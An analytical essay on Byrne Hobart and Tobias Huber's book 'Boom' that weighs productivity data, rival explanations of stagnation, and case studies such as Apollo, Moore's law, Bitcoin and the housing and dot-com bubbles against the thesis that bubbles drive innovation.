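# Hobart and Huber's "Boom": the thesis that bubbles can end stagnation

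## What stagnation do Hobart and Huber say bubbles can end?

*Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation* is a book about technological progress by Byrne Hobart, a finance writer, and Tobias Huber, a philosopher and investor. Stripe Press, the publishing arm of the payments company Stripe, released it on 19 November 2024. Hobart and Huber argue that rich countries have invented less and grown more slowly since about 1970, largely because they have lost their appetite for risk, and that bubbles, which most people see as financial disasters, can restore it.

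Part I of the book sets out the stagnation problem and a theory of bubbles. Part II presents case studies, including the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the big corporate laboratories of the mid-20th century, Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals), fracking and Bitcoin. Part III turns to philosophy and religion, drawing heavily on Martin Heidegger and on René Girard, a French theorist who held that people learn what to want by imitating each other. *Bubbling Up*, a review in Arena Magazine, called the conclusion "quasi-religious", which seems fair, since Hobart and Huber liken bubbles there to the Christian idea of messianic time.

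Hobart writes *The Diff*, a newsletter on finance and technology, where he remarked in February 2023 that Silicon Valley Bank was technically insolvent, shortly before the run that brought it down. Huber earned his doctorate at ETH Zurich under Didier Sornette, whose group builds models of financial crashes. His thesis, *Accelerating Innovation* (Huber, 2021), already put bubbles at the centre of a theory of innovation, with Bitcoin and clean energy as its cases. In Frontier's *Masters of Boom*, an interview with both men, Huber said he got the idea for *Boom* when he learned that the investors Peter Thiel and Max Levchin and the chess champion Garry Kasparov had planned a book on the same question and dropped it.

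According to *Are We Under-Bubbled?* in The New Atlantis, Hobart and Huber are both partners at the technology investment firm Anomaly. Huber told Frontier that they were turning their joint investing into a fund because "we need to practice what we preach." Investors in speculative technology benefit when others become keener on it, so the two have a financial interest in promoting their thesis. This doesn't refute the thesis, but it is a reason for caution where the evidence is thin.

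### What counts as a bubble

In finance, a bubble usually means a period when an asset's price rises far above its fundamental value, the value its likely future income would justify. For example, a share whose future payouts are worth about $10 today is in a bubble if it sells for $40 because each buyer expects to find another who will pay $50. Hobart and Huber give this standard account themselves, in which unrealistic expectations pull prices away from fundamentals, imitation pushes them further, and a crash brings them back.

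The bubbles Hobart and Huber defend form around "a definite vision of the future", and the people who share that vision, including investors, commit to it far more heavily than usual. In his thesis, Huber gives a sharper definition, in which people commit more to a project than a standard cost–benefit analysis could justify. Neither definition requires a price, so the Manhattan Project was a bubble by Huber's sharper one, though it had no shareholders and nobody could trade it.

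Reviewers have objected to this. The New Atlantis reviewer found several definitions of "bubble" in the book and was unsure what qualifies. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* judged the claim that bubbles are good "somewhat true", partly because Hobart and Huber had redefined the word in ways that help make it true. The complaint is partly fair, because a well-run government weapons programme has little in common with what people fear about bubbles, so its success can't do much to reassure them about the stock market.

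### How large is the slowdown?

Economists usually track technological progress indirectly, through *total factor productivity*, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Suppose that in one year a country's hours of work rise by 1% and its stock of machines, buildings and software rises by 4%. If labour accounts for two thirds of production costs and capital for one third, combined inputs grow by (2/3 × 1%) + (1/3 × 4%) = 2%. If output grows by 3%, the remaining growth of about 1 percentage point is the growth in total factor productivity. On the podcast Complex Systems, Hobart described this measure as an error term that somebody eventually labelled.

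The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does essentially this calculation, dividing an index of output by an index of combined inputs. It warns in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) that the remainder reflects efficiency gains, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses, as well as new technology. Less invention is therefore only one possible reason for a fall in the remainder's growth rate.

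Hobart told City Journal that this kind of productivity grew by about 2% a year in the mid-20th century and that the rate has roughly halved since about 1970. The official index, in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), starts in 1948 and allows a check. It stood at 47.9 in 1948, 76.3 in 1973 and 108.4 in 2025, which gives these average rates:

| Period | Growth in total factor productivity, per year |
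|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 1.9% |
| 1973–1995 | 0.3% |
| 1995–2005 | 1.5% |
| 2005–2025 | 0.7% |

So Hobart is about right, and if anything he understates the slowdown. Growth fell from 1.7% a year before 1970 to 0.8% after, or from 1.9% to 0.7% if the dividing line is 1973. Because growth compounds, had the 1948–1973 pace continued, the index would now be near 200, and the same labour and capital would be producing about 85% more than they do.

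On Complex Systems, however, Hobart applied the 2% figure to output per hour of work, which, unlike total factor productivity, also rises when workers simply get more equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts growth in output per hour at 2.0% a year for 1987–2025, so his claim of a slowdown from 2% holds only for total factor productivity.

The table also shows that growth nearly stopped for two decades, recovered most of its earlier pace for one, and then slowed again. Any explanation of stagnation has to account for that recovery. The figures cover only the United States, while Hobart and Huber write about the West in general.

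### Cowen, Gordon and Thiel

In his thesis, Huber credits what he calls the "Stagnation Hypothesis" mainly to the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon and to Thiel. The three explain the slowdown differently.

The phrase "low-hanging fruit" comes from Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011), which argues that much of the growth of the 20th century came from gains that a country can make only once, such as building basic infrastructure or extending schooling to nearly everyone. Hobart told City Journal, for example, that a country can get richer by finding the clever children on its farms and in its tenements and sending them to Princeton, but the gain doesn't repeat, because their own children will go to Princeton anyway. According to *It's So Over, We're So Back*, a review in American Affairs, Cowen also saw unproductive spending on government, health care and education as a cause of stagnation,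 and said that productivity had been basically flat since 1973. That was a good description of total factor productivity until the mid-1990s, but by 2011 the official index was 27% above its 1973 level.

Gordon's argument in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) depends on general-purpose technologies, inventions like electricity or the internal combustion engine that can be used almost everywhere. Hobart's account of electrified factories shows why their effects are so large and so slow to arrive. A factory running on water power had to stand near a river and take all its power from a single turning shaft, so its builders packed the machines into a tall block around the shaft, and adding an assembly line meant rebalancing everything else. With electric motors, a firm could build on cheap land, spread out on one floor and expand a line at a time. Manufacturers took decades to make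 changes like these. Once they had realized the gains, growth slowed until a comparable technology came along.

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, emphasised the gap between computing and the physical world. In his essay "The End of the Future" (2011) and in *Zero to One* (2014), written with Blake Masters, he argued that computing ("bits") had advanced rapidly while the physical world ("atoms") had stood still. *On the Bubble* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation's favourable review of *Boom*, gives the example of transport speeds, which have barely improved in half a century. Thiel thinks people have lost *definite optimism*, the belief that the future will be better in some specific way that they can plan and build. A vague confidence that things will improve somehow gives nobody a reason to build anything in particular.

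The remedy for stagnation depends on whether opportunities ran short, as Cowen and Gordon argue, or people stopped pursuing opportunities that still existed, as Thiel argues.

Cowen has since become more hopeful. According to Arena Magazine's reviewer, he has said in recent years that artificial intelligence, biotechnology and green energy are new low-hanging fruit. In an endorsement on the bookseller Abbey's page for *Boom*, he wrote that temporary bubbles helped progress with the railways and the internet and will probably do so with AI. The CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, also expects productivity to grow faster as AI spreads. In his endorsement on the same page, Thiel repeats his older theme that the truly deluded people of the dot-com years were those who wanted to put off the future indefinitely. Neither endorsement is entirely independent, since Cowen read the book early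 and mentioned it to Patrick Collison of Stripe, and the book draws on Thiel's ideas throughout.

### Why Hobart and Huber call stagnation a choice

Hobart and Huber side with Thiel. They call Cowen's low-hanging-fruit argument "plausible" but say it leaves too much out, because culture and science have slowed along with the economy. They cite the many remakes of *Star Wars* and *Spider-Man* as evidence that culture has slowed, along with recommendation algorithms that feed people more of what they already liked. For evidence that science has slowed, Huber's thesis relies on a 2020 paper by Peter Cauwels and Sornette, who counted the discoverers and inventors active in each year, in total and per million people, and found that both counts had declined since the early 1970s.

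It isn't clear that this evidence counts against Cowen's low-hanging-fruit account, since science would also slow down if the easy discoveries had already been made. A count of known discoverers also understates recent work, because scientific recognition can take decades. The argument then rests mostly on culture, but profit is a simpler motive for making film sequels.

Hobart and Huber instead attribute stagnation to "a generalized form of risk intolerance that permeates all of society". They trace this intolerance to several sources, including ageing. Hobart told Frontier that as more voters have already done reasonably well, politics shifts towards reducing risk, and that falling birth rates leave fewer people with a personal stake in the distant future.

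Hobart and Huber also link stagnation to money. The New Atlantis reviewer says the book complains at length about the end of Bretton Woods, the post-war system in which governments tied their currencies to the dollar and the United States tied the dollar to gold. Since that system broke down in 1971, the world has used fiat money, which no government promises to exchange for metal. Hobart and Huber argue that when money steadily loses value, people value the future less and invest less in it, so inflation discourages risk-taking.

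The date closely matches the productivity break, but so do the dates of many other events, including the 1973 oil shock. Inflation could also have the opposite effect, because it reduces the value of cash and so gives savers a reason to move into shares or start-ups. If inflation were the main cause of slow growth, productivity growth should have recovered when inflation was low. But between 2007 and 2019, American consumer prices rose by less than 2% a year, and total factor productivity grew by only 0.6% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

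Their argument about policy is stronger, or at least more familiar. They argue that economic growth depends on creative destruction, in which new firms ruin old ones and take over their workers and capital. Governments try to protect totals such as national wealth and employment, so they intervene to prevent failures, which keeps workers and capital in the old firms. In a passage that Bayesian Investor quotes, Hobart and Huber compare "capitalism without bankruptcy" to Christianity without hell, and add that suppressing risk only causes more of it to build up. No politician can campaign for economic collapse, so slow decline is the default. They conclude, "Stagnation, in other words, is a choice." In Lux Capital's *Why financial booms and busts are the key to our progress*, a conversation with both authors, Huber likewise said that stagnation is a cultural problem that people can solve and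 is not "hard-coded" into the economy.

Huber thinks the underlying cause is religious. He told Frontier that secular societies have given up on anything transcendent, and that people without a source of ultimate meaning don't stake their lives on grand projects. It is hard to say what evidence would count for or against this. If fear of risk causes stagnation, then anything that raises a society's tolerance for risk might help end it, and Hobart and Huber think bubbles do this better than almost anything else.

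### Other causes of the slowdown

Some of the evidence that risk aversion is to blame for stagnation concerns language. Reason's editors, introducing the interview *Byrne Hobart* (2024), point to a rise in words associated with caution, worry and risk in contemporary writing. That is suggestive, but it can't show that risk aversion caused the slow growth, because people who have lived through decades of slow growth might well write more anxiously as a result.

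Productivity data by industry create a more serious difficulty. Fernald (2014) studied the slowdown that began shortly before the 2008 financial crisis. He found it concentrated in industries that make information technology or use it heavily, and interpreted it as a return to normal after nearly a decade of exceptional gains from computers. If a society-wide fear of risk had caused the slowdown, it should have appeared more evenly across industries. That fear would also have had to ease around 1995 and return about ten years later. Hobart and Huber could answer that the good decade included the dot-com bubble, and that their thesis predicts a bubble would lift a society out of its caution. The productivity figures alone can't show whether the bubble or the technology caused the gains. Fernald's finding also doesn't explain the earlier slowdown, which began in the early 1970s.

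Hobart takes the rival explanations seriously. He told City Journal that the "most defensible theory", and the one to start from, is that a set of general-purpose technologies became practical in the late 19th century, spread through the 20th, and ran out. That is close to Gordon's position. He also sees some merit in the view that regulation stifled progress in rich countries, and he suggested to Lux Capital that governments let the makers of advanced chips build first and face environmental review later. Regulation is hard to separate from risk aversion as a cause, because a society that fears risk will probably write more rules, and those rules may be how risk aversion does its damage.

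The burden of knowledge is easier to distinguish from a lack of courage, because braver researchers would still have just as much to learn. As a field accumulates results, newcomers need longer to learn enough to add to it. Hobart recalled an anecdote from a biography of the physicist William Shockley that around 1930, a graduate student who read the new textbooks faster than the professor did would know more physics than the professor. Nobody can do that now. If people do their most original work young, as Hobart believes, then every extra year of training takes up one of their best years.

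Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, doubts that slow progress needs explaining. According to an essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), he sees the rapid advances of the 19th and early 20th centuries as the anomaly and slow progress as the historical norm. Hobart's own account of history is consistent with this, since he told City Journal that for most of the human past living standards did not visibly change within a lifetime. If Smil is right, the present counts as stagnation only in comparison with one exceptional period.

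In a passage of the book quoted by the American Affairs reviewer, Hobart and Huber write that stagnation and decline are "caused by a rise in societal risk intolerance". In conversation they claim less. Huber spoke to Frontier of "a myriad of causes", with risk aversion as a key one. Hobart told City Journal that people are right to be suspicious of any single-cause theory of something so complicated, especially something economists found only because it looked like a measurement error. This weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it also implies that reducing caution would restore less growth. If caution accounts for a quarter of the slowdown, curing it recovers about a quarter of the lost growth, unless the bold projects that follow happen to produce a new general-purpose technology.

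Hobart and Huber spend little of the book showing that the slowdown happened. The host of the Lux Capital conversation counted this in its favour, because most writers on the subject write almost entirely about the problem and hardly at all about solutions. The Bayesian Investor reviewer saw it as more of a drawback. Another book, *Where Is My Flying Car?*, had already convinced that reviewer of the stagnation, but the reviewer wrote that someone meeting the idea for the first time in *Boom* would probably still be puzzled by it. Citing the official productivity series would have cleared up much of that puzzlement about the American economy, but there is no comparable series for the wider claim about culture and meaning.

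## How could a bubble speed up technology?

Hobart and Huber think bubbles can cure the fear of risk, which would be worthwhile even if that fear explains only part of the slowdown. Their explanation builds on ideas from the economic historian Carlota Perez and Sornette's group at ETH Zurich.

### Perez's cycles and the Social Bubble Hypothesis

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Perez divides industrial history since the late 18th century into five technological revolutions, each lasting about half a century. The first brought mechanised factories, water power and canals, and the fifth brought computers and the internet. As Huber describes Perez's model, each revolution begins with an *installation* phase, in which a financial bubble draws excessive capital into the new technology. The bubble bursts at the *turning point*, and the technology then spreads through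 the rest of the economy in the *deployment* phase.

Investors can lose their money in this process while the public keeps what that money built. Sornette (2007), in *Nurturing Breakthroughs*, gives the example of British railway shares in the 1840s. Few of the railways earned enough to justify their cost, but Britain got an extensive network ahead of other industrialising countries. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* makes a similar point about the fibre-optic cable that bankrupt telecoms firms left behind after the dot-com crash.

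Perez's half-century cycles are too long to explain why a particular group commits to a particular project. Huber explains this with the *Social Bubble Hypothesis*, which holds that collective over-enthusiasm is an essential part of major innovation. He presents it as the small-scale mechanism behind Perez's cycles. Sornette had set out the idea in his 2007 paper, where he extended the word "bubble" beyond markets.

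Sornette argues that a few discoveries earn most of the returns from innovation and most attempts earn little, so cautious people don't try and society misses the rare successes. During a bubble, people forget the risks and try anyway, which is why he calls bubbles "a necessary evil".

His model of word of mouth suggests how such enthusiasm could grow. Suppose each person who takes up an idea passes it on to *n* others on average. If *n* is below 1, a campaign that convinces *S* people directly convinces *S*/(1 − *n*) in total, which is 2*S* when *n* is 0.5 and 10*S* when *n* is 0.9. Once *n* reaches 1, the idea can spread through the whole network. A small rise in people's willingness to listen can therefore turn a hobby shared by a few people into a mania.

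In his thesis, Huber divides a social bubble into four phases:

1. A small group of technologists, investors and early users strongly supports a new idea.
2. Their inflated expectations attract attention and money, which makes other people less afraid of the risk.
3. The investment seems to confirm the idea, so new ventures multiply, spending rises and share prices climb.
4. Interest runs out or the project ends, and money may leave and prices crash.

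These phases fit many bubbles, but also plenty of ordinary projects, since most successful ventures start with a few supporters, attract money and eventually stop growing. The phases alone can't show that excess enthusiasm helped speed up the technology.

Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, gives a simpler economic reason why over-investment might help. He argues that innovation is chronically underfunded because most of its benefits go to people other than the innovator. Suppose a project costs 100, returns 90 to its investors and is worth 300 to society. Sensible investors will turn it down, but in a mania they may fund it, lose 10 and leave everyone else better off. This argument doesn't depend on a shared vision. However, other remedies, such as research subsidies, could also address the underfunding, and a mania sends money to fashionable technologies, which may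 not be the ones with the largest public benefits.

### Investing because others will

Hobart puts more weight on coordination. He told City Journal that in the 1990s the internet provider AOL could afford to send out so many free trial discs because Amazon, Yahoo and the newspapers were giving people more to do online. Amazon could invest heavily because providers were rushing to connect everyone. Each side's spending made sense only if the other side spent too.

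As an illustration, suppose that an internet provider and an online shop must each decide whether to spend 10, and that each earns 30 only if both invest. Their profits are then:

| | Shop invests | Shop holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider invests** | Provider +20, shop +20 | Provider −10, shop 0 |
| **Provider holds back** | Provider 0, shop −10 | Provider 0, shop 0 |

If the provider thinks the shop will invest with probability *p*, its expected profit from investing is 30*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* is greater than one third. The same holds for the shop. If each puts the other's chance of investing at 20%, neither invests, and each misses a profit of 20. A bubble can raise both estimates to, for example, 50%. Both firms then invest, and each earns 20 because the other invested too.

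The firms in the example above are in a coordination game, because a firm that expects its partner to invest also wants to invest. Hobart says instead that firms in this position "escape the prisoner's dilemma", and the reviewer in The New Atlantis describes the book's argument in the same terms. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, so becoming more confident that the other will cooperate changes nothing. The correction helps Hobart's argument, because a bubble works mainly by changing expectations, and in a coordination game that can be enough to get both firms to invest.

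The problem gets harder as more firms have to invest together. If a firm needs nine others to invest and gives each an independent 85% chance of doing so, the chance that all nine will is only about 23%, so it should stay out. Hobart told Lux Capital that a moon mission had this problem. Nobody had a reason to develop a spacesuit unless somebody else was building a spacecraft, and many parts had no market unless all of them got built. President Kennedy signaled to everyone to start at once by setting a deadline of the end of the decade.

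Optimism helps only if the joint project is worth doing. If both firms invest and customers then spend 5 with each of them instead of 30, both firms lose money they would have kept without the bubble. Hobart accepts this and says the two sides have to be "deluded in the right way". Firms can also coordinate without a bubble, by signing contracts or merging, but that is difficult when the partners they need don't exist yet.

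### Trying several routes at once

A bubble can also save time through *parallelisation*, which means doing work at the same time, at higher cost, that people would otherwise do in sequence or not at all. *How Bubbles and Megaprojects Parallelize Innovation* (Hobart, 2020) covered this idea before the book, with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as its main example.

In 1942 nobody knew which bomb design would work or how to make enough of the right material. The Manhattan Project therefore pursued several methods of producing enriched uranium and plutonium at plants in different parts of the country. Hobart told City Journal that not all of them worked, but enough did to supply a test bomb and the two bombs of different designs that the United States used in the war. A smaller budget might have forced the managers to pick one method, and Hobart said a bad choice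 would have produced a "boondoggle".

A bubble's extra money can pay for trying several routes to a technology at once. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with a 40% chance of success. The chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one works is 78%. Trying the routes one after another gives the same 78% and is cheaper on average, because the team can stop at the first success and would pay for about two routes instead of three. But if each route takes two years, trying them in sequence could take six years, and Hobart thinks a project like that would run out of money and enthusiasm first.

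The 78% figure depends on the routes being independent. If all three rely on the same untested physics, they may fail together, and the chance of success could be as low as 40%. Hobart acknowledges some luck, since the bomb turned out to be physically possible. Pursuing several routes at once also takes a large budget and a deadline, which a war can supply as well as a bubble.

### Talent and belief

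Hobart compares a bubble to an industrial cluster, except that it brings people together at one time as well as in one place. Just as people who want to make films move to Los Angeles, people who wanted to go to the moon had to join the effort in the 1960s. Fear of missing out leads investors to make foolish decisions, but Hobart thinks it is healthy for people choosing what to work on, because without it they might spend their careers on the second or third most important thing. He told Lux Capital that a boom attracts visionaries, people who love hard technical problems, and people who just want to get rich, and that they can all end up working on the same thing.

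A bubble redirects talent without creating much of it. Hobart himself says that the supply of smart people limits many hard projects, so a bubble speeds up technology overall only if its recruits would have done less valuable work elsewhere. In 1963, scientists worried that Apollo would drain talent from other fields.

To keep such people committed, a project needs a shared belief that can survive ridicule. Hobart and Huber distinguish a *filter bubble*, a group that closes itself to outside opinion because it believes it knows something others don't, from a *speculative bubble*, a public mania in which rising prices and fear of missing out draw in more participants. According to Bayesian Investor, their examples of filter bubbles range from the vaccine maker Moderna to the conspiracy theory QAnon. The difficulty is that a filter bubble feels much the same from the inside whether its belief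 is true or false. The New Atlantis reviewer worries that the book could lead a reader to join the next Theranos, the blood-testing company that used fraud to hide the failure of its technology.

A belief can sometimes come true because enough people share it. Money is the clearest example, since people accept it because they expect others to. A shared belief can also persuade engineers and politicians to commit to building a rocket, but whether the rocket flies doesn't depend on what they believe. Hobart and Huber's argument is therefore much stronger where the main obstacle is getting people to act together than where it is an unsolved scientific problem.

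The book treats this kind of commitment as close to religious. Hobart and Huber argue that Bitcoin benefited when its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, disappeared, because followers could then treat Nakamoto's early writings as scripture. The book draws on Girard's theory of imitation to explain the psychology. The theory plausibly explains how enthusiasm spreads, but it applies equally well to manias that produce nothing.

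### Was Apollo a bubble?

In *Bubbles in Society*, Gisler and Sornette (2008) give the most detailed account of a government programme as a bubble. They used histories, biographies, budgets and opinion polls to look for signs of over-enthusiasm in the Apollo programme.

Apollo's funding rose suddenly, from $160 million in 1962 to almost $3 billion in 1966, when it made up about two thirds of NASA's budget. By 1972 it had fallen to $601 million. At its peak the programme employed 400,000 people and involved 20,000 companies. Some people took extraordinary risks. John Stapp, an air force researcher who studied how acceleration affects the body, strapped himself to a rocket sled and endured a deceleration of 40 times the force of gravity. The astronaut Gus Grissom said that the conquest of space was "worth the risk of life", and died in a fire during a test in 1967.

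The evidence of public enthusiasm is weaker. In 1964, between 64% and 69% of Americans favoured landing an American on the moon, but by the summer of 1965 a third wanted to cut the space budget and only 16% wanted to raise it. Gisler and Sornette count the remaining two thirds as "positive", which treats everyone who didn't ask for cuts as a supporter. Congress kept increasing the funding anyway, largely because Lyndon Johnson and NASA's head, James Webb, kept arguing for it. Kennedy had worried about the cost and twice proposed going to the moon jointly with the Soviet Union. This looks more like determined political leadership than public mania.

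Gisler and Sornette conclude that Apollo produced many innovations, often at a cost out of proportion to the returns, although they allow that the returns may yet prove positive. Apollo is therefore better evidence that enthusiasm can get a very hard thing done quickly than that the result was worth the money.

Apollo and the Manhattan Project are also doubtful examples of bubbles. The government set Apollo's goal and paid for it, and it ran the Manhattan Project in secret under military command. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, in its favourable review, concedes that these programmes might not seem like bubbles in the conventional sense. If any large project with committed staff counts as a bubble, it is easy to show that bubbles produce breakthroughs, because most large breakthroughs needed such a project.

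Hobart argues that bubbles and state projects have more in common than people usually think. He told City Journal that both concentrate money and talent on one task in a short time and let people do in parallel what they would otherwise do in sequence. He accepts that they have very different checks and balances, and he told Lux Capital that state projects attract fewer mercenaries than bubbles do.

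This is a reasonable defence of studying them together. But if Apollo got the benefits of concentration without speculation, those benefits don't require speculation, and a government that wanted faster progress could fund a big programme and leave the stock market alone. Hobart and Huber can still argue that the American state has become much worse at such programmes since the 1970s, so private manias may be the more realistic option today. Hobart does think the state was far more capable between the 1930s and the 1970s.

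### Moore's law without a prophecy

Moore's law involves private firms and fits the coordination argument much better. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling regularly and expected this to continue. Hobart told Lux Capital that the industry then organised itself around that expectation. Software companies designed programs that would run badly on existing computers but well on the next generation. Chip companies built processors too powerful for existing software because they expected new programs to need them. As long as Microsoft and Intel trusted each other to deliver on time, both could rationally build products that had no market yet, which on this view made Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

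Bayesian Investor considers this claim mostly false and points to Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright described in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. Under this law, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output (the number ever made) doubles, because manufacturers learn from experience. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, a $100 part will cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $51 after three. If total output also doubles every two years, the cost falls by 20% every two years, which looks like a law about time even though nobody predicted it.

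Both explanations can be partly right. Learning requires production, and production requires customers, so the trust between chip and software makers may have kept output growing fast enough for costs to keep falling. In that case, the prophecy affected the speed of progress, but much of the progress still came from learning. Measuring how much the prophecy added would require comparing chips with products that had similar growth in output but no public timetable, and Hobart's account doesn't include such a comparison.

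### Bitcoin's five bubbles

Of all these cases, Bitcoin is the one where the link between speculation and the technology is most direct. Huber and Sornette (2020), in *Boom, Bust, and Bitcoin*, combined a history of the currency and its believers with data on prices and on how long people held their coins. They identified five bubbles:

| Period | Starting price | Peak price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
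| April–June 2011 | $1.00 | $28.90 | 29-fold |
| May–August 2012 | $4.80 | $13.20 | 2.8-fold |
| January–April 2013 | $13.40 | $230 | 17-fold |
| October–December 2013 | $123.20 | $1,156.10 | 9-fold |
| March–December 2017 | $975.70 | $20,089 | 21-fold |

Huber and Sornette argue that each boom made the network stronger. Bitcoin pays "miners", people who run computers that process and secure its transactions, in new coins. When the price rises, mining becomes more profitable, so miners add computing power and the network becomes harder to attack. This makes the coins more attractive, and the rising price brings in press coverage, start-ups and new buyers. Many buyers sell in the crash that follows, but some keep their coins, so each cycle leaves behind a larger group of committed holders. The first holders were cryptographers and libertarians, followed by technology investors, and then by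 the general public and financial institutions. The process can also reverse, as in 2018, when falling prices drove computing power away.

Huber and Sornette conclude that bubbles were necessary for Bitcoin's adoption. Their mechanism is partly convincing, because a new currency has little value until many people hold it, and the hope of getting rich gives them a reason to hold it early. However, they define adoption as buying and holding coins in the hope that the price will rise. A speculative bubble therefore increases adoption almost by definition, even if nobody uses Bitcoin to buy anything.

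Hobart and Huber begin a comparison with Bitcoin by mentioning earlier digital currencies that failed, such as DigiCash, which went bankrupt in 1998. But those currencies differed from Bitcoin in other ways too. DigiCash had a company at its centre and too few merchants accepted it, so the lack of a bubble may not be why it failed.

### The problem with choosing successes

The whole book has the same weakness. Stripe Press says that Hobart and Huber track "some of the most significant breakthroughs of the past 100 years" and work out how they happened. Wild enthusiasm would make no difference if ambitious projects succeeded 20% of the time with or without it. But an author who studied only the enthusiastic successes would still find enthusiasm behind every breakthrough they examined.

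Showing that bubbles help would also require examining bubbles that produced nothing and technologies that advanced without a bubble. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch study "non-bubbles" alongside bubbles. Sornette's original list is somewhat more balanced than the one in *Boom*. It includes the Human Genome Project, which cost about $3 billion and which he considered badly oversold in 2007. It also includes the excitement over cloning that followed Dolly the sheep, which had mostly faded by then. But it has no breakthroughs that happened without a bubble, so it can't test his claim that bubbles are necessary.

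Any such test is difficult if, as Sornette believes, a few rare successes account for most of the gains from innovation. Whether bubbles appear beneficial then depends heavily on whether the sample includes one of those successes. He made this point about government spending on research, where he thinks estimates covering only a few major discoveries are unreliable at best. It applies just as much to a book with a handful of case studies.

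Huber is more cautious about this in his thesis than he and Hobart are in *Boom*. He calls Bitcoin's singular nature "a fundamental problem" for his analysis and asks whether anyone could repeat its origin. He also leaves open how far entrepreneurs or governments could create a bubble on purpose. If they can't, the theory may still explain some past breakthroughs, but a country wanting to end its stagnation would have to wait for the next bubble and hope it formed around something useful.

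## Which bubbles do good, and can anyone tell in advance?

Hobart and Huber favour *inflection bubbles*, whose investors bet that the future will differ sharply from the past, and warn against *mean-reversion bubbles*, whose investors bet that present trends will continue. Mean reversion is a statistical term for a figure's tendency to return to its average, and these investors trust prices or loan defaults to stay close to their historical pattern. In a passage that Stratechery quotes, Hobart and Huber write that a mean-reversion bubble is about "the numbers after the decimal point" and an inflection bubble is about "orders of magnitude". In their example, Amazon was more than a slightly better bookshop because it had unlimited shelf space and could recommend books to each reader.

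The two kinds also differ in how investors pay. Some buy with *equity*, their own money in exchange for part-ownership, with no promise of repayment. Others use *leverage*, which means investing with borrowed money. Arena Magazine's reviewer calls this distinction the most important in the book. It works roughly as follows:

| | Mean-reversion bubble | Inflection bubble |
|---|---|---|
| **What investors assume** | Present trends will continue | The future will be very different |
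| **How they pay** | Mostly with debt | Mostly with equity |
| **When prices fall** | Borrowers have to sell, which pushes prices down further | Owners lose money, but few have to sell |
| **What remains** | Little new technology | New technology and skills, sometimes infrastructure |
| **Main example** | American housing in the 2000s | The dot-com boom of the 1990s |

### Why borrowed money makes a crash worse

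Suppose two investors each buy an asset for $100, one with equity alone and the other with 90% debt, and its price then falls by 30%. Leaving out interest, they end up like this:

| | Equity alone | 90% debt |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor's own money** | $100 | $10 |
| **Loan** | $0 | $90 |
| **Value after the fall** | $70 | $70 |
| **Investor's loss** | $30 (30%) | $10 (100%) |
| **Lender's loss** | $0 | $20 |

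The equity investor is poorer but can keep the asset and wait for a recovery. The borrower has nothing left once the price has fallen by 10%, and the lender bears the rest of the loss. A $20 loss on a $90 loan is 22%, and a bank that lost 22% on most of its loans would fail.

Forced sales start well before that. Suppose the lender caps the loan at 90% of the asset's value. After a fall of only 5%, the asset is worth $95 and the investor's own stake is $5, which is enough to support $50 of assets. The investor has to sell $45 worth, nearly half. If many investors are in the same position, their sales might push the price down another 5%. Each investor's stake would then halve again, to $2.50, and each would have to sell nearly half of what they have left. Each round of sales also lowers the value of assets that other people own, including people who borrowed cautiously or not at all.

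### Housing and the dot-com boom

Hobart explained the American housing bubble to the writer Patrick McKenzie in *Boom, busts, and long term progress with Byrne Hobart*, an episode of the Complex Systems podcast. Lenders had much more data on house prices, though nobody had found a radically better way to build houses. The data helped lenders make more loans and bundle mortgages into securities. They sold each bundle in slices, with the riskiest slice taking the first losses.

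Suppose a bundle is worth $100. The bottom slice absorbs the first $10 of losses, the middle slice the next $10, and the top slice the remaining $80. If borrowers default independently, losses might come to about $5 every time, and the top slice is safe. If they tend to default together, losses might be zero four times out of five and $25 the fifth time. The average is still $5, but the top slice sometimes loses money.

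Defaults turned out to be linked. The historical data came from people who had qualified for loans under the old system, but the new securities funded loans to people whom lenders would once have refused. Many borrowers also looked creditworthy only because they had jobs created by the house-building boom.

Even so, Hobart says that many of the highly rated slices performed about as well as investors had expected. He blames the crisis on investors who had bought them with very short-term loans, some putting up only $3 for every $100 of securities. A lender who had lent the other $97 would lose $2 if the securities were worth only $95, so even a small doubt was a reason not to renew the loan. When enough lenders refused, prices collapsed, although the quality of the underlying mortgages had fallen far less.

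On this account, debt caused most of the damage, and the belief that the future would resemble the past mattered because it made the debt look safe. This also helps explain why debt and that belief, the two features in Hobart and Huber's distinction, tend to occur together. Lenders get at most repayment with interest, even if a wild vision comes true, so they prefer assets with a long and reassuring history.

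Dot-com investors had no such history to rely on. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe eToys, an online toy shop worth $7.7 billion in February 2000, 35% more than the established chain Toys "R" Us. The chain sold as much in one day of 1999 as eToys did all year. By the time eToys closed in March 2001, its shares had fallen from $86 to 9 cents. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, rose from 1,005 in August 1995 to 5,132 in March 2000. By September 2002 it had fallen to 1,185, wiping out $4.4 trillion of market value.

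Most of these losses were in equity, as Stratechery notes, but some investors borrowed. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that customers of the online broker E*Trade were over seven times as likely to buy with borrowed money as those of the traditional broker Merrill Lynch. The Chicago Fed also links both the dot-com and housing booms to bad outcomes afterwards. But American unemployment peaked at about 6% after the dot-com crash and 10% after the housing crash, and this difference still supports Hobart and Huber's case.

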